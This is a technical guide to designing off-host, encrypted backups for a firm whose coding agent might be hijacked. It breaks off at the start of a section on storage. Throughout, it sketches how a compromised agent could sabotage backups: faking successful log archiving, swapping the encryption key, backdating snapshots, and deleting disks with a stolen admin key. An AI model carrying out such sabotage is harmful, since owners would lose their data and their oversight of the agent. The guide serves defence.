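Restoring the right files does not always make it safe for an agent to resume work. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a restore brings back the old files but leaves that record in place, the agent may release the infected version as verified. In another attack in the paper, a restored agent made a payment twice because the restore had not reversed the first one. The recovery experiment did not examine whether an agent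 could safely resume work after a restore. Some tools also do not restore everything. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes snapshots that omit most file permissions, so damage to those permissions could remain after a restore.

The recovery experiment used one simplified agent on Linux and kept both backup stores on the same host. It therefore tested separation by account, but not off-host storage or an attacker who controls the kernel. At the example firm, a protected folder on the developers' server would stop the coding agent from deleting exports through its ordinary account. But the agent could use the administrator's key in the settings file to delete the server's whole virtual disk, including the protected folder. An attacker who took over the kernel could also ignore the folder's permissions. A copy on another machine would survive both attacks if that machine was also out of the agent's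 reach.

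## Getting the data out: who starts the export and what it contains

The recovery experiment kept its protected store on the same host as the agent. To put a copy on another machine, an owner has to choose which machine starts the transfer, because that machine needs a credential for the other. In a push arrangement, the agent's machine sends the data to storage. In a pull arrangement, a separate backup machine logs in and reads the data. The storage system, the cloud provider or the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) can also copy the disk without involving the operating system that uses it.

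### Push: the agent's machine sends

Push is usually the easiest to set up, since the server needs only an outgoing connection. But the server must hold a storage credential, and an agent with shell access can probably find it. The credential should therefore allow adding new files and nothing else.

Permission to add files often includes permission to replace them. In Amazon's S3 storage service, an upload normally overwrites any object with the same name. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes an optional header that makes the upload fail if the name is already in use, but a hijacked agent could leave the header out. Since November 2024, a bucket's owner has been able to set a policy that requires the header, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024). Under that policy, a credential used to upload new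 exports cannot overwrite earlier ones.

Many backup programs also need to read the store. They check what earlier backups contain to avoid sending the same data twice, so a server that can write backups can usually read all of them. Plakar's *Threat model* lists the lack of a write-only credential as a known limitation. Zebroo's *Encrypted Offsite Backup (restic)* describes a way to avoid this when backing up customers' servers that run the business software Odoo. Each server keeps its own list of what it has already sent, and the receiving service accepts uploads and reveals only whether a file name is taken. The server encrypts everything before sending it, with a key that cannot decrypt it.

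Other published designs give the sending machine more power than it needs. *Encrypted off-site backup*, written for a personal AI-assistant system, keeps the passphrase in a Mac's keychain and pushes the backups to GitHub from the same Mac. It describes the Git history as immutable, but Git lets anyone with push rights rewrite a branch unless the host forbids it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* includes a script that uploads a database dump every night, and it suggests adding a command to delete old dumps. A credential that allows this also allows deleting the dumps that are still needed, so the clean-up should run on another machine under another account.

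A hijacked agent with a strict write-only credential can still stop the export, send junk or upload enough data to fill the storage. It may also be able to make the owner's clean-up delete the good exports. restic's *Removing backup snapshots* describes how this could happen in restic, an open-source backup program that lets the client choose the date on each backup. Suppose the clean-up keeps only the newest backup from each of the last three weeks. An attacker adds three empty backups, each dated slightly later than the genuine one for that week, and the next clean-up deletes the genuine ones. Keeping everything from a fixed period, as the NCSC advises, prevents this until the period runs out. An owner can also have the storage record arrival times by its own clock and base the clean-up on those, so backdating has no effect.

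Push can also fail because too many machines send at once. Zebroo measured a write speed of 8.5 MB per second on its shared storage. At that speed, 100 customers sending 5 GB each would take about 16 hours, and the transfers would run into the following night.

### Pull: a separate machine reads

In a pull arrangement, the agent's machine holds no credential for the backup storage. The backup machine holds that credential and the login for the agent's machine. ANSSI's *IT Backup* (2025), a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, recommends that the backup server start every connection and that backup accounts have as few privileges as possible.

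When the backup machine pulls the data, a hijacked agent can still refuse the login, slow the transfer or present false data. It cannot delete earlier exports, because nothing on its machine gives access to the backup storage. The backup machine also records a refused login, and the agent cannot erase that record. If the agent's machine pushes the data instead, the storage receives nothing when the sender stops, so someone has to notice that an export is missing.

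The backup server's login should be read-only, which some tools make difficult. *Backing up in pull mode* describes a method for the backup program Borg in which the backup server mounts the client's whole disk. This requires administrator access to the client, so an intruder on the backup server could do unlimited damage to the client. Backing up PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, requires less access. According to *pg_basebackup*, the tool of that name can copy every database on a server through a login that has only replication permission. An intruder on the backup server could still read all the firm's data, but could not use that login to change it.

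The backup machine also has to treat everything it reads as hostile input. Borg's mounting method runs programs from the client's disk on the backup server, which would give a hijacked agent a way in. Another Borg method lets the client use an SSH key during the backup, and whoever controls the client can also use any other keys loaded at the same time. Borg's documentation recommends a separate key for each client, restricted to one command on one backup store.

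Ordinary file-copying tools such as rsync can have similar weaknesses. CERT/CC's *Rsync contains six vulnerabilities* reported in January 2025 that a malicious server could read and write any file on a machine that connected to it with rsync 3.3.0 or earlier. A backup machine that pulls data may connect to an rsync server on the agent's machine, so a hijacked agent could have used these flaws to reach the machine that held the copies. Newer versions fix them, but the backup machine should still do as little as possible with the data it reads, saving it as files without unpacking them or running anything inside.

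Database dumps need the same caution, although they look like plain data. PostgreSQL's *pg_dump* documentation warns that restoring a dump runs code chosen by the administrators of the database it came from. A flaw described in PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8714* (2025) also let such an administrator plant commands that would run outside the database, on the computer doing the restore. PostgreSQL fixed the flaw in August 2025, but the original warning still applies. A test restore therefore belongs on a disposable machine with no credentials for the backup store.

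Owners can combine push and pull. In the layout Plakar recommends, the client pushes to one store, which then copies the data to two others whose keys the client never has. This works only if the copying adds files and never deletes them, because an exact mirror would also repeat any deletions made in the first store.

### Copying from beneath

Whoever controls the hypervisor, the storage system or the cloud account can copy the server's disk from the layer beneath it, without a credential on the server or a login to it. An agent confined to the server cannot refuse the copy or give the copying program a false version of a file, because the program reads the disk directly.

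However, the agent at the example firm can act outside the server. It could use the administrator's key from the settings file to cancel the schedule and delete the copies. The copies are also only snapshots, so the firm would need a second account, outside the first one's control, to copy them out regularly.

ANSSI suggests combining occasional copies of a virtual machine's whole disk with more frequent backups of its data, made by a program inside the machine. Some applications, including databases, may have trouble restarting from a disk copy, and a disk copy may not suit requests to restore particular files. A program inside the machine makes it easier to restore individual files, but it runs with high privileges and gives attackers another target. If the machine encrypts its own disk, the disk copy is also encrypted, which hides its contents from the people who handle backups. However,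 the copy is useless unless the owner has kept the disk's key somewhere else.

### What a compromised machine can put in an export

No arrangement can guarantee that the data was correct when it left the machine. restic's design assumes that the machine being backed up can be trusted. rustic's *Threat Model*, which reproduces restic's for a compatible program, calls this the most basic requirement for a trustworthy backup. An intruder who controls the machine can steal the backup password or alter the data before the program reads it. If the storage is append-only, the intruder cannot change older backups, so the owner can still restore those made before the compromise.

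Pull does not remove this limit. If a hijacked agent replaced the program that reads the example firm's database with one that leaves out half the customers, the backup machine would receive a well-formed but incomplete export. Copying from beneath would still capture every customer, because the full data remains on the disk. But if the agent changed suppliers' bank details in the database itself, the wrong details would be on the disk too, and all three arrangements would copy them.

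Exports made before the compromise therefore stay sound. Later ones are evidence to examine, and are worth keeping because they may hold several days of genuine orders that exist nowhere else, as well as traces of what the agent did. ANSSI warns that backups may contain malicious code after an incident, and advises reinstalling applications from the vendor's signed files and scanning business data before restoring it. Nobody knows at first when the compromise began, so the owner may have to reclassify an export from sound to suspect as the investigation goes on.

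### Copying a database while it is in use

If a backup program copies a busy database's files one after another, the copy might contain an order but not the matching payment, because orders keep arriving while the program works. PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup* states that such a copy is usable only if the administrator first shuts the database down. An owner who cannot stop the database every night has to use a logical dump, a storage snapshot or continuous log archiving.

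A logical dump is a file of instructions and data for rebuilding a database. PostgreSQL's dump program captures the data as it stood when the dump began, and people can keep using the database while it runs. According to a copy of the PostgreSQL manual hosted by 2ndQuadrant, dumps generally load into newer versions and onto different kinds of machine, while PostgreSQL's other two backup methods depend closely on the server's version. A dump therefore suits an export that has to work without the original system. The owner can also restore a single table from it.

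A dump covers one database and leaves out the user accounts shared by all databases on the server, which need a separate export. It can restore the database only to its state when the dump began. Restoring a large dump can be slow because the server has to rebuild every index, and PostgreSQL's documentation doesn't generally recommend dumps as the regular backup of a production database except in simple cases. The export's login must also be able to read every row. If access rules hide some rows from it, the dump program by default stops with an error instead of writing a partial export.

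A storage snapshot captures the whole disk at one instant. When PostgreSQL starts from the copy, it recovers as it would after a power failure, using its write-ahead log, a running record of every change, so the snapshot must include that log. A snapshot can only restore everything on the server, not a single database. If the data and the log are on different disks, the storage system must capture both at exactly the same time, which some systems cannot do.

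Continuous log archiving uses the same log. As PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains, the owner keeps one full copy of the database files and every log file written since. To recover, the server loads the full copy and replays the log up to any chosen moment. If an agent deleted the example firm's tables at 5 p.m., the firm could stop the replay at 4:59 and lose about a minute of work instead of 15 hours.

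This method also restores the whole server rather than one database. The log doesn't record edits to configuration files, so those files need a separate backup. Replay cannot continue past a missing log file, so the sequence must be unbroken.

Each log file is normally 16 MB, and the server archives it only when it is full. On a quiet server that could take hours, so the owner can force a new file every minute or so. One file a minute adds up to 1,440 files and about 23 GB a day, but nearly empty files compress well. Zebroo measured about 16 KB for a compressed file from a quiet server, which would reduce the daily total to about 23 MB.

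ANSSI treats an RPO below 24 hours as a job for replication, which keeps a second live database in step with the first. Replication works well against a broken disk, but it can do harm when an agent deletes data by mistake, because the replica normally repeats the deletion within seconds. A log archive is the better choice because the owner can replay the log and stop before the mistake.

A hijacked agent could exploit the way PostgreSQL archives its logs. The server runs a command to copy each finished log file, and if the command reports success, the server is free to reuse the file. An agent that could edit the server's settings might substitute a command that copies nothing and always reports success. Log files would then be missing from the archive, but the server would show no error. Only a check at the receiving end can reliably detect this. Zebroo's backup server checks for missing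 files without decrypting anything, because the files are named in sequence.

### What a full export contains besides the database

A firm that restores only its database may still be unable to operate. The example firm would also need the following.

| Also in the export | Why a restore needs it |
|---|---|
| Uploaded files | The database may hold only references to invoices, pictures and attachments |
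| Agent state | The agent's memory and instructions shape what it does after the restore |
| Infrastructure definitions and their state files | DataTalks.Club lost its platform after its agent swapped in an old state file |
| Access rules | People and programs need their permissions back, including the database accounts that a dump omits |
| Scheduled jobs | Billing and backups will not start by themselves, and the agent may have added jobs of its own |
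| Domain records | Customers' computers use them to find the rebuilt system |
| Data from hosted services | Payments, e-mail and support tickets may exist only at another company |
| A record of which credentials existed | People need a complete list in order to revoke every key the agent could have used |

The last item should give each credential's name, owner, permissions and creation date, but not the secret itself. ANSSI adds the software and instructions needed to rebuild the backup system, along with its catalogue of what each backup contains. An agent's files may be spread over several folders, so it helps to check the list against what the agent can write to.

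Several of these items are stored outside the developers' server. To push them from that server, the firm would have to give it tokens for the domain registrar, payment company and mail service, and the agent could then reach those services too. The backup machine should fetch these items itself with read-only tokens.

An export can also be missing its most important part without anyone noticing until they try to restore it. Zebroo's earlier system sometimes sent attachments without the database. The program now reports a failure if it finds no database or if the attachments folder is empty, since an empty folder usually means that a disk is not connected. It still tries to send either one if the other fails. The program in *Encrypted off-site backup* only logs a warning when a folder of notes is missing and sends the rest, which is enough if someone reads the log every day.

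It is safer to export the database before the attachments. The restored system then has a few files it doesn't need, whereas exporting the attachments first leaves some records pointing to missing files.

### The manifest and where to keep it

A manifest lists the items in an export with a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and any change to the contents produces a different value. PostgreSQL's base-backup tool automatically writes a manifest with each file's size, modification time and checksum. The default checksum detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, so an owner worried about a hijacked agent should choose SHA-256 or a longer hash from the same family.

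A strong hash doesn't help if the manifest is stored beside the export, because someone who can alter both can change the data and calculate a new hash to match. For any backup an adversary might reach, PostgreSQL recommends storing the manifest in a secure location and later checking the backup against it. The manual for its checking tool includes an example of this procedure.

In a push export, the sending server writes the manifest, so a hijacked agent can put anything in it. The receiving side should calculate its own hash of the data as it arrives. Zebroo has the sender and the receiver each calculate a hash and compares the two. It also lets the sender add lines to the manifest but never remove any, so a compromised server can't list fewer files than it did before.

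Manifests can leak information, too. Odoo names each attachment after a hash of its contents, so anyone with a copy of a document could hash it and check the manifest to learn whether the customer had it. Zebroo's manifest therefore names only the encrypted bundles. The example firm could keep two manifests. A detailed one, with each table's row count, would be encrypted inside the export. A short one, with the export's name, size, hash and arrival time, would stay readable in an account the agent cannot reach. A matching hash proves that the export hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that its contents were correct.

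### One night at the example firm

Suppose the firm has moved its exports to a bucket in a second cloud account, which the first account doesn't control. A small backup machine runs in the second account. The developers' server has a credential that can only add new files to the bucket, and nothing on the server can log in to the backup machine.

At 1:30 a.m., the backup machine uses read-only tokens to collect the firm's cloud permissions, infrastructure files, domain records, and the day's data from the payment and mail services. It also lists which credentials exist in each account. None of this passes through the server where the agent works.

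At 2 a.m., the server starts a logical dump of the database and a separate export of its user accounts. It encrypts the data during the export and uploads it under a name that includes the date. The upload takes just under an hour. The server then sends the day's new attachments, the agent's memory and instructions, the list of scheduled jobs and, last, its manifest. It finishes at about 3 a.m.

The backup machine then reads the new files and calculates its own hashes. If they match the server's, it adds a line to the short manifest in the second account. It does not unpack anything. Once a week, a disposable machine loads the latest export to check that it works.

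At 4 a.m., the backup machine looks for each expected part by name, so the arrival of one can't hide the absence of another. Zebroo split its own backups in two after finding that newly arrived attachments made a customer's storage look up to date when the database had stopped arriving.

The backup machine also compares sizes. Much of each day's new data replaces existing data, so the total should change slowly. An alarm at 10% would sound if the dump fell below 36 GB or rose above 44 GB. If the machine compared each dump only with the previous night's, an attacker could remove 3 GB a night without triggering the alarm. Also comparing it with the export from four weeks earlier would catch this on the second night. ANSSI recommends looking for unusual data volumes, slow networks and changes to the backup settings.

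Compressing the export makes its size a more sensitive sign of tampering, because encrypted data hardly compresses. If the firm's dump normally compressed to 10 GB and an attacker encrypted the tables, the next export would be close to 40 GB. Checking the size would not reveal a change that barely affects it, such as a new bank account number.

The deadline should be tight. Suppose the agent disables the export job on Monday afternoon. When the alarm sounds at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, the data in the newest export is 26 hours old, and about 2.2 GB of changes exist only in the live database. Zebroo's alarm sounds only after a customer has gone 48 hours without a backup. At the example firm, it would sound at 3 a.m. on Wednesday, with 49 hours of changes, about 4.1 GB, at risk.

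The alarm has to be out-of-band. If an export is missing, the backup machine phones the person on duty through an account whose credentials are not on the developers' server. It does not wait for the server to report a failure, so a hijacked agent cannot prevent the call by suppressing the server's failure reports. In case the backup machine itself breaks down, an outside monitoring service phones the same person if it has not received the machine's daily signal by 4:30 in the morning.

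## Encrypting exports so that the agent's machine cannot read them back

Every export is a full copy of the firm's data on somebody else's equipment. If the example firm keeps 30 nightly exports unencrypted, anyone who can read the bucket can take the whole customer list from any of them without touching the live database. The person taking it could be a dishonest employee of the storage company or a stranger who found a token in published code.

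Cloud providers generally encrypt the files they store but decrypt them for any request with read permission. This encryption protects against a stolen disk but not a stolen token, so the firm has to encrypt each export before uploading it. *Lamassu* (Shah and So, 2015) notes that data encrypted near its source stays encrypted in every storage system it later passes through, which makes it easier to use storage the owner doesn't trust.

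A hijacked agent on the developers' server can already read the live database, so hiding last night's export from it gains little. Older exports may contain data that is no longer in the database, such as records that customers have since asked the firm to erase. An attacker who steals the decryption key could also keep using it to read exports long after the firm has cleaned the server. Whether the server has to hold that key depends on the type of encryption.

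### One password for writing and reading

The backup program restic uses the same password to make backups and to read them. To run backups unattended at night, the server has to store that password, and an agent can probably find it there, just as it could find a storage credential.

According to restic's description of its design, everything in a repository, restic's name for a backup store, is encrypted with a master key rather than directly with the password. The repository also holds a small key file containing the master key, encrypted with another key that restic computes from the password. This computation is deliberately slow, to hinder anyone who steals the key file from guessing the password. Several people can have their own passwords, each with a separate key file that contains the same master key.

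Changing a password is therefore quick, because restic replaces one small file and leaves the data unchanged. But an agent with the password can print the master key with a single command and send it elsewhere. Changing the password afterward doesn't help, because the stolen key still decrypts any old or new backup whose files the attacker can get. According to restic's documentation, append-only storage doesn't prevent this, since the client can still read from it. If several servers share the repository, the attacker can read the backups of all of them.

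The owner's only remedy is to create a new repository with a new master key, then either copy the old backups into it or start again. Thirty nightly backups at the example firm would take up about 98 GB, with 40 GB for the first and 2 GB for each of the others. Downloading them at 100 megabits per second would take a little over two hours, and uploading them again would take as long. In the forum discussion *Questions and thoughts on restic security*, one participant estimated that re-encrypting a large repository could take months. Re-encryption can't protect files the attacker has already downloaded.

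In the same discussion, restic's designer defended the arrangement, arguing that a new master key would have to go into every key file, which requires everyone's password, and that an owner who discovers a theft will probably cut off the attacker's access to the files first. A user objected that restic's stated purpose is to store backups where other people might be able to read them. The designer agreed that the documentation had been unclear and expressed regret about this part of the design. The documentation now states the limitation.

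Plakar has the same weakness. Its background program also keeps the unlocked key in memory, so an agent that can send it commands may not need the passphrase. Plakar's developers write that adding a mode in which a machine contributes data it cannot decrypt would reduce the damage most.

### A public key on the server

Public-key encryption provides such a mode, using a public key to encrypt and a secret key to decrypt. The server holds only the public key. People keep the secret key, which is the recovery key, away from the agent's machine.

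age (2026), an open-source tool for encrypting files, works this way. It uses hybrid encryption, which means that a fast ordinary cipher encrypts the data and the public key protects only the cipher's key. The file format's specification, C2SP's *age-encryption.org/v1*, sets out the steps for age's standard type of key:

1. The server generates a random 128-bit file key, which it uses for this export and no other.
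2. It derives a second key from the file key and a fresh random value, then encrypts the data with it in chunks of 64 KiB (65,536 bytes). The encryption covers each chunk's position and whether it is the last one, so decryption fails if anybody alters, reorders or cuts off chunks.
3. It generates a one-time secret number and combines it with the public key to produce a shared secret.
4. It encrypts the file key under a key derived from the shared secret and puts the result in the file's header, along with a public value computed from the one-time number.
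5. It discards the file key and the one-time number.

The third step relies on a mathematical operation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse with today's computers. Let *B* be a fixed point on an elliptic curve. If the recovery key is the number *s*, the public key is the point *P* = *sB*. The server generates the one-time number *e*, writes *E* = *eB* in the header and computes *eP*, which equals *esB*. During a restore, the person with the recovery key computes *sE*, which equals *seB*, the same point. Anyone who has only *P* and *E* cannot work out that point.

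The public-key step handles 16 bytes, however large the export is. A 40 GB dump has 610,352 chunks, each with a 16-byte check value. The check values add about 9.8 MB in total, or 0.02%. Encrypting the export to a second recovery key adds one entry to the header and doesn't require another 40 GB copy.

A hijacked agent could still copy the data before the server encrypts it, or save that night's file key before the server discards it. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), a design for small firms' cloud data, distinguishes a stolen file key, which opens one file, from a stolen secret key, which opens all of them. Because the secret key was never on the server, an agent that takes over on Tuesday can't read Monday's export. Once the firm has cleaned the server, new exports are private again without a change of keys.

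One owner of an OpenClaw agent set up this kind of export in 2026. *I Spent Nights Training My AI Assistant* describes a script that compresses the agent's workspace at 3 a.m., encrypts it with age and uploads it to a bucket. The owner chose age over the upload tool's built-in encryption, which would have kept the decryption keys on the agent's machine. But the agent runs the backups itself, and its machine holds the credential for the bucket. Unless the owner restricted that credential, an attacker who couldn't read the exports could still delete them.

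The post gives a command that creates both keys but doesn't specify where to run it. If the owner runs it on the agent's machine, the agent could copy the secret key before the owner moves it. Deleting the file afterwards may not erase the key, because data is hard to erase from solid-state drives, as Valsorda, one of age's two designers, notes in *age and Authenticated Encryption*. The owner should create the pair on a computer the agent has never controlled and copy only the public key to the server.

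### The cost in storage and checking

restic saves space by deduplication. It splits files into pieces and stores only the pieces that are new. age uses a fresh file key every night, so the same customer record encrypts to different bytes each time and nobody can recognise the repetition. Thirty full exports from the example firm would take up 1,200 GB, compared with about 98 GB in restic. If the dumps compressed to 10 GB each before encryption, the total would fall to 300 GB.

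Some designs recover much of the saving from deduplication. Shah and So used convergent encryption, which derives each block's key from the block's own contents, so that identical blocks encrypt identically and the storage system can drop the duplicates. In its simplest form, this lets anyone who can guess a block's contents encrypt the guess and look for a match. Bupstash, another backup program, prevents outsiders from testing guesses by labelling each piece of data using a secret value shared by the machine that writes the backups and the person who can decrypt them. The machine can hold a "put key" that cannot decrypt anything. A hijacked agent could then presumably steal the labelling secret and test guesses, but it couldn't read the backups. In *Introducing Bupstash*, the program's developer reports storing more than 400 snapshots of a 40 GB home directory in about 50 GB.

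A server without the recovery key also can't check its own backups properly, which can interrupt routine work. In *Are key privilege separation and backup rotation compatible?*, a user of Tarsnap, an online backup service, describes a server with a write-only key whose nightly backups began to fail after the user deleted an old archive from another machine with the full key. The repair command needed permissions the server didn't have. Tarsnap's founder, Percival, advised running the repair on the other machine and copying the resulting cache back to the server. This kept the server's key write-only, but a person had to do extra work.

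A more dangerous problem is that a hijacked agent could replace the public key in the export script with the attacker's. The exports would arrive on time and at the usual size, but only the attacker could open them. The backup machine couldn't detect the switch from the header, because age's standard headers don't reveal whose key they use. If the firm didn't try to decrypt an export until it needed one, it would discover only then that every export since the switch was useless.

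Regular test decryption reveals this, but the disposable machine that runs the firm's weekly test shouldn't hold a key that opens every export. age's programming library avoids this by letting one computer decrypt the header and another decrypt the data. An ordinary header with one recovery key is less than 200 bytes. A person could fetch it from the bucket, decrypt it on a machine the agent has never been able to control, and give the disposable machine only that export's file key. If the agent had switched the public key, the header wouldn't open. The person should choose which export to test, because a compromised test machine could otherwise request the file key to a different one.

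In a pull arrangement, the backup machine can encrypt the data after reading it, which keeps the public key out of the agent's reach. The backup machine then handles unencrypted data, so it needs more protection than one that only stores encrypted files.

### Proof of origin

Anyone with the public key can encrypt a file with it, so successful decryption doesn't prove that the firm's server made the export. Valsorda gives the example of a cloud provider that cannot alter part of a backup encrypted with age without detection, but can replace the whole file. The owner might notice that the expected data is missing, or might restore the file and run a program that the provider planted in it.

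Valsorda points out that nobody can make a valid file for age's standard type of key without knowing the public key, so an owner could stop the storage provider from forging exports by keeping that key secret from it. With a separate key pair for each server, the owner could also tell which server's key an export used. But keeping the key secret doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, because the agent's machine has to know it. It also fails if the export has two recovery keys, because either keyholder can extract the file key and put new contents under the old header.

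The short manifest works better because the backup machine records each export's hash and arrival time in it, so a later replacement wouldn't match the entry. The machine can also record which credential uploaded the file.

The other remedy is a digital signature. The server signs each export with a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Tarsnap uses one 2,048-bit key pair for signing archives and another for encrypting the keys that protect the data. Because the pairs are separate, a machine can sign backups without being able to decrypt them.

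Valsorda warns that signatures and encryption don't combine perfectly. If the server encrypts and then signs, an attacker can replace the signature with their own and appear to be the sender. If it signs and then encrypts, the recipient can encrypt the signed contents to someone else, as if the sender had intended it. Neither matters much for a firm that accepts signatures only from its own server's key and sends the exports to itself. The practical advantage of encrypting first is that the backup machine can check the signature without the recovery key.

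The server must sign exports without a person present, so it must be able to use the signing key, and a hijacked agent on the server can use it too. The agent could create a false export tonight, give it last month's date and sign it with a valid signature. The backup machine's record would show that the file arrived tonight, so the firm could refuse to accept it as last month's export. For exports that arrived before the compromise, a valid signature and a matching arrival record are good evidence that the server made them and nobody replaced them. A valid signature on a later export shows only that whoever signed it could use the key.

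### Keeping and splitting the recovery key

The firm has to keep the recovery key safe from thieves and still be able to find it years later. An ordinary age secret key is a line of 74 characters, which is easy to print. The NCSC suggests readable text or a QR code for the paper copy in a safe. The firm should print this copy using a clean machine and a printer that the agent can't reach.

A hardware token is more convenient. age supports YubiKeys, small devices that can hold a secret key and decrypt with it internally. Valsorda sets his to require a physical touch for every decryption, so someone who takes over the laptop can't read all its secrets at once. The key normally can't leave the device, so losing the device means losing the key. The firm should therefore encrypt every export to at least two keys, for example one on a token and one on paper.

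age can also encrypt to a developer's existing SSH key, which is normally for logging in to servers, but this is risky for backups. Developers may discard an old SSH key because they can easily register another. age's documentation adds that SSH keys held on YubiKeys cannot decrypt files. A firm could encrypt exports to such a key for months and discover the problem only during a restore.

Exports that a firm keeps for many years may need post-quantum keys, since an attacker could store copies and wait for a quantum computer that can break ordinary keys. age has supported post-quantum keys since version 1.3.0. The public key is about 2,000 characters long, but hybrid encryption works in much the same way, as *KEMs and Post-Quantum age* explains. age refuses to encrypt one file to both a post-quantum key and an ordinary one, because an attacker would target the weaker key. A firm whose tokens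 support only ordinary keys would have to choose between the tokens and post-quantum protection.

Anyone who finds a complete key on paper can use it to decrypt the backups. The firm can instead split the key into shares, a set number of which will restore it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a two-of-three split, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line.

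A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Suppose the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3. The line is

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11).

The shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and *f*(3) = 16, which becomes 5. Each holder also needs to know the number of their share. To recover the secret from the first two shares, step back along the line from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 by subtracting the slope:

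*f*(0) = *f*(1) − [*f*(2) − *f*(1)] = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

The second and third shares work as well, since 3*f*(2) − 2*f*(3) = 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because someone who knows only that *f*(1) = 10 can draw a line through that point from any secret between 0 and 10. For example, a secret of 4 would need a slope of 6, and a secret of 0 a slope of 10. All eleven secrets remain equally likely. A real key uses the same arithmetic with enormous numbers, so guessing the secret is infeasible.

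Suppose that over some period, each piece of paper has a 10% chance of getting lost and a separate 10% chance of someone copying it. These invented figures are high, but they make the trade-off easy to see.

| What the firm keeps | Chance that it loses the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 10% | 10% |
| Three full copies | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three shares, any two of which restore the key | 2.8% | 2.8% |

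The figures hold only if the risks are independent. If two shares are in the same password manager, one break-in exposes both, and an agent that can open the password manager can read the exports. The whole key also exists on the computer that splits it and on the one that reassembles it, so both computers have to be clean.

If a share leaks, the firm can keep the same recovery key and refresh the shares by adding a second line that passes through zero. If that line has a slope of 5, the holders add 5, 10 and 4 (15 modulo 11) to their shares, which become 4, 1 and 9. The secret is still 7, because 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. But combining the leaked first share, 10, with the new second share, 1, gives 19, or 8 modulo 11, instead of 7. Nobody has to reassemble the key to do this, but the holders must destroy their old shares. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) discusses refreshing shares in systems that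 divide secrets among several servers, where it allows gradual recovery from a break-in without replacing every key at once.

### Limiting what one stolen key can open

Refreshing the shares doesn't help if someone has already stolen the whole recovery key, because every export made for that key is then readable. The firm can limit the loss by periodically switching to a new key pair. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* handles rotation by encrypting new files to the new public key and keeping the old secret key for the files that need it. Unlike changing restic's master key, this doesn't require re-encrypting the stored data.

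If the firm changed keys every three months and kept exports for 90 days, it would rarely need more than two recovery keys at a time. It could destroy each old key once the last export encrypted with it expired. An attacker who had downloaded those exports earlier could then no longer open them by stealing the key. The firm should store the keys separately, or the same thief may take both.

Recent research on messaging apps addresses a harder version of this problem. Users often want to recover their message history after losing a phone, but few keep a secret key on paper, so servers have to help. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a key-recovery system developed by researchers at Signal and UC Berkeley. But *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit* (Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers, 2026) argues that existing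 systems were designed with too little attention to what happens if someone compromises the servers. Such a break-in could expose nearly all users' messages.

Gupta and colleagues propose replacing the backup servers regularly and having each new one generate its own independent keys. This is meant to keep earlier backups secret after a server's keys leak and to make the system secure again once the intruder is gone. The design can also let a user's friends help recover a key. They proved its security and benchmarked it, and it runs on ordinary hardware. A firm that can keep a printed key in a safe doesn't need recovery servers, and adding some would give attackers another target. It can still use independent keys for exports from separate periods.

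### Attacks and accidents that lock the owner out

Strong encryption makes the recovery key a single point of failure. Valsorda sometimes encrypts data in order to delete it later by throwing away the key. An owner who loses the recovery key does the same to their backups by accident. The OpenClaw owner lists losing the key among the dangers of the nightly export, because without it "every backup becomes a paperweight".

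An agent could also make exports unreadable on purpose if the key is in a cloud account. Many firms encrypt their buckets with a key held in the provider's key-management service. Even if the bucket blocks every request to delete an export, an agent whose account can delete the key needs only one command to make all the exports unreadable. The fourth of the NCSC's principles covers this threat and mentions an attacker who modifies the key. Some providers wait before destroying a key, but as with deleted backups, the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. The NCSC also recommends an alert when anyone changes the encryption policy.

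Encrypting with age before the upload doesn't remove this danger if the bucket adds its own layer of encryption, because a person with the age key would still need the cloud key to get the file out of the bucket. Any cloud key that protects the exports therefore belongs in the second account.

Attackers can get the same result without deleting anything by encrypting the stored files again under their own key. In *Abusing AWS Native Services* (13 January 2025), Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, reported two recent victims of an attacker it named Codefinger. The attacker looked for leaked or published AWS credentials that could read and write files in S3 storage, and used those rather than exploiting a flaw in AWS.

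Since 2014, S3 had offered encryption with customer-provided keys, where the customer sends a key with each request and AWS uses it to encrypt or decrypt the file but doesn't store it. Codefinger generated a key and had AWS encrypt the victims' files with it. AWS logged only a value computed from the key, which was not enough to reconstruct it. The attacker then scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left ransom notes with a Bitcoin address and a warning that changing the account's permissions would end the negotiations.

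*Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, noted that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier version when someone overwrites a file. Halcyon's statement ten days earlier that there was no known way to recover the data without paying was therefore too broad.

The token that the example firm first gave its agent could overwrite exports. If it could also read them, a hijacked agent could have carried out the same attack. The recovery key would not have helped, because it removes only the firm's own encryption, and the attacker's would be on top of it. A credential that can add new files but not read or overwrite old ones would have blocked the attack. Halcyon also recommends a policy that stops unauthorised accounts from using customer-provided keys. That blocks this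 method, but an attacker who can read and overwrite files could still download them, encrypt them elsewhere and upload the results under the same names.

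## Where the copy is kept and who can delete it

A recovery key is useless if the exports it decrypts are gone, and an attacker can delete an encrypted file without reading it. Whether an agent can delete the copy depends on where the owner keeps it and how the storage handles delete requests.

### What the agent would have to compromise

| Where the copy is | What an agent needs in order to destroy it | What else could destroy it |
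|---|---|---|
| On the same volume as the live data | Permission to delete the volume | A disk failure |
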